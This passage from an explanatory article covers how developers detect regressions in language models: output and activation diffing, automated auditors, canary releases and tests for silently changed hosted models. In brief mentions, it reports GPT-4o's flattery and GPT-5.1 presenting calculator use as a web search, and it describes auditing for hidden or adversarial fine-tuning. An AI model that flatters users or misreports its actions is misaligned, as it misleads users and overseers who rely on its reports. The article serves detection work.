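Several other faults escaped because the tests ran under different conditions from the product. A typical battery starts a new conversation for each item and finishes within minutes, so it would never trigger a bug that needs an idle hour. It may also lack the feature that breaks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high on a set of puzzle games once the test software kept the model's earlier reasoning and allowed it to summarize long sessions. Test software that always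 discards earlier reasoning couldn't have detected the Claude Code bug, because every version of the model would already have been working without that reasoning.

Tests can also miss faults that a model corrects before giving its final answer. Suppose a stray Thai character breaks a line of code. A programming agent runs the code, reads the error message and fixes the line, so the benchmark records a pass, even though a user would have waited longer and paid for more tokens. A user who asked only for an explanation in English would see the stray Thai text in the answer. Tests could miss occasional bad tokens from a quantized model in the same way. Recording how many steps and tokens each test item took, as well as whether the final answer was right, would reveal some of these faults.

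Faults that affect few requests barely change average accuracy. Suppose each misrouted request was 20 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer. When 0.8% of requests were going to the wrong servers, overall accuracy would have fallen by 0.16 points. With a 10% flip rate, a developer would need about 240,000 items for an 80% chance of detecting that drop. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, accuracy would have fallen by 3.2 points and 600 items would have been enough, but only if they went through the same routing as users' requests during that hour. Tests sent straight to a correctly configured server would have shown no loss, however many items they included.

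Before the GPT-4o release, testers warned OpenAI that the model seemed "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the scores. That is understandable, since the warning was vague and the good A/B result was a number, but the A/B test didn't measure what the testers had noticed. OpenAI could have checked the warning with little effort by writing a hundred prompts in which users propose bad ideas or ask for reassurance, and comparing the old and new models' answers. Testers' impressions are most useful when someone turns them into a test like this before the release.

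Users can also complain when there is no large regression. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI investigated several weeks of reports that Codex had got worse. A team spent a week testing explanations and found no single large cause, but it did find slightly worse results on some older hardware and a token-selection bug that could make answers switch language mid-sentence, which affected under 0.25% of sessions. Performance also fell each time Codex summarized a long session to make room, and more sessions were reaching that point. Users had been connecting more tools to Codex as well, so some of the decline they noticed may have come from changes in how they used it. Like Anthropic, OpenAI moved its staff to the same setup as its customers.

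Developers chose to publish all of these cases, mostly after many people had complained. The cases show that each kind of failure happens, but not how often or which is most common. Regressions that tests catch before release are rarely reported publicly, and those that nobody notices can't be. Programmers who use an agent all day are also more likely to notice a fault and post about it than a few people writing to ChatGPT in Hungarian, so the published cases probably underrepresent regressions that affect small groups of users. Even a detailed account can leave out the number needed to judge the tests. OpenAI says it released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but it doesn't say how many other candidates its tests had stopped.

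## How can developers find regressions no test was written for?

A test battery covers only what its designers thought to measure, and nobody at OpenAI had thought to measure how often its models mentioned goblins. Some methods therefore start without a list of tasks and search for any difference between the reference model and the variant. A person then decides whether the difference is harmful.

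### Comparing answers to ordinary requests

The most direct method gives both models the same everyday requests and has a language model describe how the answers differ. This needs no answer key. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, did it in four steps:

1. Take 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and collect an answer from each model.
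2. Have a language model list the differences within each pair of answers.
3. Group similar differences and have a language model sum up each group as one claim, such as "the new version uses more tables".
4. Have a judge model check every claim on 500 prompts that played no part in the first three steps.

The last step measures each claim's frequency and accuracy. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the claim applies to one of the answers, and accuracy is how often it points to the right model on those prompts. A claim that describes no real difference between the models would have an accuracy of about 50%.

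Kempf and colleagues tried this on two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found undocumented changes. The newer preview wrote in a more structured, less conversational way. A text search confirmed part of this. The share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%.

Kempf and colleagues also tested a Gemma model that had been fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. The method missed this assumption because the model never expressed it on these prompts. It did find that the variant's answers were shorter and contained more made-up facts. The claim about made-up facts applied to 26.5% of the new prompts and had an accuracy of 72%, meaning it was right on roughly 95 prompts and wrong on roughly 37. They describe such findings as side effects of the fine-tuning rather than the behaviour they were looking for,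 but these side effects are what a developer wants to find in regression testing.

The method needs only about 3,000 model calls, not counting the judge's checks of the claims. However, a fault that affects one request in 1,000 would appear about once in the sample, too rarely to form a group. Random sampling also makes answers from the same model differ, so it makes sense to first run the same steps on two sets of answers from the reference model, where any reported difference is a false alarm.

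A person still needs to review the claims, because the same change can suit some users and not others. For example, more tables may please someone comparing phone contracts but annoy someone using a screen reader. Kempf and colleagues also recommend checking important claims by hand, because judge models can be unreliable.

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares two models by searching a body of text for narrow contexts in which one predicts the next word better than the other, such as "were" in "if you were". This can reveal a loss too small to show in a full reply, but a person must still work out whether users would notice it.

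#### Using the developer's own traffic

WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, so recent requests from a developer's own users are a better sample. OpenAI's simulation of ChatGPT traffic, described earlier, uses such requests. It forecasts known misbehaviour and also includes an automated search of the new replies for misbehaviour nobody has listed. In a retrospective test, the search found that GPT-5.1 used the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. Williams and colleagues say the search would have caught this before release, but they call the evidence limited because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the method can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

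Real requests contain medical histories, contracts and other people's names. OpenAI used only conversations from users who allow their data to improve its models, and its software removed identifying information first. A developer without such permission can use public conversations, but the results may be less accurate. Williams and colleagues' forecasts of misbehaviour rates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT traffic. Software can also compute total variation on users' requests and report only averages by language or topic, so that no employee reads the requests.

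Agents are harder to replay because they act on things outside the conversation, and a developer can't risk real files to test whether an unreleased variant would delete them. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools. At first, a judge model mistook the simulated session for the real one in only 11.6% of pairs. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance, once the simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, past tool replies and read-only access to network services.

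### Comparing the models' internals

A developer who has both models' weights can also compare their activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes for each token on the way to its output. Researchers call this model diffing, though Kempf and colleagues also use the term for comparing answers.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses a surprisingly simple version. It runs both models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning and keeps the activations from a middle layer for the first five tokens. For each position $j$ it averages the difference over the $n$ texts:

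$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h^{\text{variant}}_{i,j}-h^{\text{ref}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Here $h_{i,j}$ is the list of activations at token $j$ of text $i$. To interpret the result, the researchers identify the tokens it makes most likely. They also add a multiple of it to the variant's activations as the variant generates text, which exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning added.

One test model had picked up a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, which nobody could have guessed from reading the training data. The average difference translated into "cat", "kitty" and "tiger". With the exaggeration switched on, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista with a "cozy cat coffee".

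The researchers gave these readings to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning for each of 33 test models. It did more than twice as well at naming the general purpose as agents that could only chat with the two models, and over 30 times better on specific details. The measurement needs only 50,000 tokens per model.

Ordinary fine-tuning is a harder case. These test models had trained on very narrow data, and mixing in unrelated text removed most of the trace. A developer also usually knows what the fine-tuning was about, and finding "law" in a legal model's activations doesn't show how its French has changed. The method is more useful for finding something unintended in the data, like the cats. The average shift in activations did cause some forgetting, though. When the researchers removed it, the variant did worse on the fine-tuning data and better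 on unrelated data.

#### Is it better than comparing outputs?

Access to internals worked clearly better than chatting in that experiment, but chatting is a weak way to compare outputs. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores both models give to possible next tokens and counts which tokens most often show the largest changes. It needs no activations, yet it found hidden fine-tuning objectives significantly better than the activation method did, including in harder cases where that method failed. Kempf and colleagues tried a similar idea, looking for the tokens on which two models disagreed most, but they mainly found differences in formatting.

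More elaborate methods have not shown a clear advantage either. A crosscoder is a separate network that learns a shared dictionary of features from both models' activations, so researchers can look for features that matter in only one model. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) tested an improved version on 10 fine-tuned models, where it beat other dictionary methods but only matched methods that use no dictionary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the dictionary can also create false alarms, because an apparent difference between two models may come partly from how the dictionary learned its features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) therefore presents the method as a first step in the search for "unknown unknowns", to be followed by other tests.

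Nobody has a good ranking of all these methods. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that one flags suspicious inputs while another describes whole models, so their published scores aren't comparable. The methods look less promising for quantized models, because rounding errors don't have a common topic for them to discover.

### Automated auditors

A sample of past requests contains only what people have already asked. An automated auditor is a language model that can test other requests by writing new prompts and adjusting them based on the replies.

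*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a system that starts from existing prompts and then writes new ones. The model under test answers tens of thousands of prompts, 30 times each, and an investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, flags unexpected behaviour. An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, each time editing the prompt and measuring how the rate of the behaviour changes. For example, if the model refused a question about kitchen knives, the agent might ask about spoons. An independent judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation for the behaviour.

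This takes a lot of computation, since the first step alone requires 600,000 answers for 20,000 prompts. The system also analyses one model at a time, so a developer looking for regressions would have to run the flagged prompts on the reference model too and keep only the behaviours that the variant shows more often than the reference does.

Other auditors hold whole conversations. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, an auditor model plays the user and any tools, and judge models score the transcript. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that the behaviour such an auditor draws out can depend on the material it receives. Extra material doesn't always make the test more realistic. When xAI's Grok tested a DeepSeek model for compliance with harmful requests, the judges gave the scenarios an average realism score of 7.82 without extra material and 7.40 when Grok had a real codebase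 to draw on. To compare two versions fairly, developers therefore need to use the same auditor, instructions and material for both. The conversations will still diverge after the first reply, so replaying the variant's worst ones on the reference model helps check whether the change caused the behaviour.

An audit can also miss a fault because the auditor asked the wrong questions. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) ran 20 independent audits of every fine-tuned model with each set of tools. Its agent, Claude Sonnet 4, could inspect the training data, question the models and run benchmarks before giving a risk score from 0 to 10. That agent was looking for danger, so a developer who also cares about poorer Hungarian has to tell the auditor to look for lost abilities. The developer therefore still needs some idea of what to look for.

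### Releasing the variant to a few users first

Simulations become unreliable when a variant does something that the recorded sessions don't contain. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for testing company agents, therefore requires developers to confirm a simulated improvement with a canary release, which sends a small share of live traffic to the new version while the rest stays on the old one.

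Suppose a service answers a million requests a day and sends 1% of them to the variant. If users normally complain about 0.5% of answers, those 10,000 requests should bring about 50 complaints a day, give or take 7. If the variant raises the rate to 0.75%, there will be about 75 complaints, enough to notice in one day. Complaints are much less likely to reveal the regression affecting Hungarian speakers in the earlier example. They send about 50 of the 10,000 requests, so a drop in accuracy of 60 percentage points means 30 extra wrong answers a day. If one user in 50 reports a wrong answer, those extra errors lead to less than one report a day.

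In a canary release, both versions have to run at the same time, because complaints also vary with the day of the week. Assigning each user to one version is better than assigning each request separately, since some faults appear only in long sessions. Even then, a developer who counts only complaints and ratings can't detect a fault that users enjoy, such as flattery.

A release rule also has to allow for ordinary variation. *TactiNavi* (2026), which describes a game coach built on a language model, requires a revision to show a statistically clear gain on the questions it is meant to improve. On cases the revision doesn't touch, answers may change no more than they do when the unchanged system is rerun. Outside the revision's scope, neither correctness nor answer coverage may fall by more than three percentage points.

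If the variant does badly, the developer moves users back to the reference model, in stages if it needs time to load on enough machines. This takes planning after compression, because a 16-bit model needs nearly four times as much memory as its 4-bit version, and a developer who has given up the spare machines can't return to it quickly. It may be enough to move only some requests, such as those in Hungarian. In conversations already under way, the reference model may imitate the variant's earlier answers.

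### Watching for changes after release

User reports cover every language and way of using the model, but they arrive after the harm has occurred and, as the cases at OpenAI and Anthropic showed, are hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints. A report becomes much stronger evidence when developers run the same request several times on both the original model and the variant. If the variant fails more often, they can add the request to the test battery.

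Repeating fixed prompts gives a steadier signal. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same 55 policy questions to five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days. Two runs of one model on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on the scale for presidential actions, and almost 4% of Gemini's judgements switched between positive and negative. Despite this variation, the study identified three changes in the services that were barely visible or invisible to users in the interface. Distinguishing these changes from the usual variation required repeated runs on each day.

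The judge can change as well. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. When Mistral-Small was updated from 3.1 to 3.2, 59% of the top-scoring 30% changed. A developer who upgrades the judge in the middle of a monitoring period could easily mistake such a change in scores for a regression in the monitored model. Developers can avoid this by keeping the old judge or having the new one rescore the stored answers.

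### Has a hosted model changed?

Customers who rent a model from a hosting company can't see its weights. The host may quantize the model to save money, or replace it, while keeping the same name on the price list. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine model developers on how openly they disclose changes and let others verify them, and the average was 44% of the possible points. Among hosting companies, the main gaps concerned quantization and changes to the underlying model.

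Gao, Liang and Guestrin gave the problem its usual form in a method called model equality testing, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. The customer collects many answers $x$ from a trusted copy of the model and many answers $y$ from the host, and measures how similar any two answers are by comparing them position by position. If $k$ is that similarity and a bar means an average over pairs, then

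$$\text{MMD}^2=\overline{k(x,x')}+\overline{k(y,y')}-2\,\overline{k(x,y)}.$$

If both sets of answers come from the same model, pairs with one answer from each set are about as similar as pairs from within one set, so the result is near zero. Randomly relabelling the answers many times shows how large the result can get by chance.

This takes many long answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method. It sends the letter "x", asks for one token in return, and records the log-probabilities that some hosts supply for the most likely tokens. These values vary slightly between requests, so the method averages each token's values over several requests, compares the averages from two periods, and again uses random relabelling to judge the difference. The paper tests the method on 290 slightly altered copies of five open models.

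| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model equality testing, 25 prompts | 0.67 | $146 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.88 | $332 |
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |

AUC is the chance that an altered model gets a higher difference score than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The alterations included fine-tuning, pruning and random noise, but not quantization, and many were tiny.

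The researchers then watched 189 hosted models every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if it was at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average. They couldn't confirm what had happened; two hosts declined to give details, and two others didn't reply. The method also works only if the host returns log-probabilities, and only 23% of the services they could reach through the marketplace OpenRouter did.

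#### Testing with text alone

The same group's next method needs only text. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two next tokens are tied. If a small change to the model then raises one token's score by $\delta$, its probability at temperature $\tau$ becomes

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta/\tau}}.$$

With $\delta=0.01$ and a temperature of 1, this probability is 50.2%, and nobody would notice the change. At a temperature of 0.001 it is 99.995%, so a host that used to return either token now almost always returns the same one.

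The researchers find prompts for monitoring by sending very short inputs three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that get more than one answer. They then monitor a model by sending five of these prompts three times each. In tests on altered open models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while model equality testing cost $67 to reach 0.88. Over 23 days, the method found lasting changes in eight of 53 hosted models. The host's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had started going to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

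A customer who suspects outright replacement can use a third method, which works because models differ in the answers they give most often when asked to pick a number or colour at random. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask five such questions 50 times each and compare the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from the genuine model. One audit costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. For the four models they studied most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time.

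But it also raised alarms when the model was genuine and only the settings had changed. With DeepSeek's model, adding an instruction such as "answer in lowercase" or "answer in JSON" triggered an alarm in at least 99% of audits. A customer may still want to know about a hidden instruction, but an alarm caused by one does not prove that a cheaper model was used.

The 16 models in that study were all different products, so the results provide little evidence about a 4-bit copy of the right model. Evidence on compressed copies is mixed. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reanalysed answers collected for model equality testing. A simple text classifier separated 8-bit and 4-bit copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from the original almost perfectly, but did no better than guessing on the 8-billion-parameter version. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity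 Test* (2025) introduced a more sensitive test and tried it on a 4-bit Gemma model. Miao and colleagues note that this test requires the customer to run the original model locally.

A dishonest host can defeat any of these checks by recognizing the test prompts and sending them to the genuine model. An alarm also doesn't show whether the change did harm, since the host may have fixed a bug. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using the cheap test to trigger a fuller investigation. For a customer, this investigation would mean rerunning a regression battery made from their own requests and comparing the results with answers saved when they accepted the service.

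### How Moonshot checks the companies that host Kimi

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open Kimi models, has a reason to check how other companies host its models, because users who get bad results from those companies' servers may blame the model. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* began by testing tool calls. It sends the same conversations to Moonshot's own service and to another host, then compares when each calls a tool and whether the call has the required format.

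For the first comparison, Moonshot's decisions serve as the answer key. Suppose its service calls a tool on 1,000 prompts and the host does so on 900, with 800 in common. The F1 score, which penalizes both missed and extra calls, is

$$F_1=\frac{2\times 800}{1000+900}=84\%.$$

Results from November 2025 show why the check needs both parts. On the test set for the K2 Thinking model, Moonshot's standard service made 1,958 tool calls and the host Fireworks made 1,703. All the calls were valid, so a check of the format alone would have found no difference. The gap is much larger than the one between Moonshot's standard service and its faster one, which made 1,984 calls, but it doesn't prove there is a fault.

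Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader set of six checks, released with Kimi K2.6. The first checks that the host enforces the right decoding settings, since wrong settings had caused many of the poor scores users reported. The others test reading text in images, answering questions about pictures, long mathematical solutions, tool calls and programming. Moonshot included the long solutions because they reveal damage from quantization and faulty caches that short tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can run the checks before users arrive, and plans to publish a ranking of the results.

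These tests are fixed, so like any other battery they can miss a fault in Korean or in a two-hour conversation. They also use Moonshot's own service as the standard for correct output. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that a developer used the tool-call check to trace failures in vLLM, a popular program for running models. Part of the fix was to replace chat templates that Moonshot itself had published in the Kimi model files and that hosts had been using.
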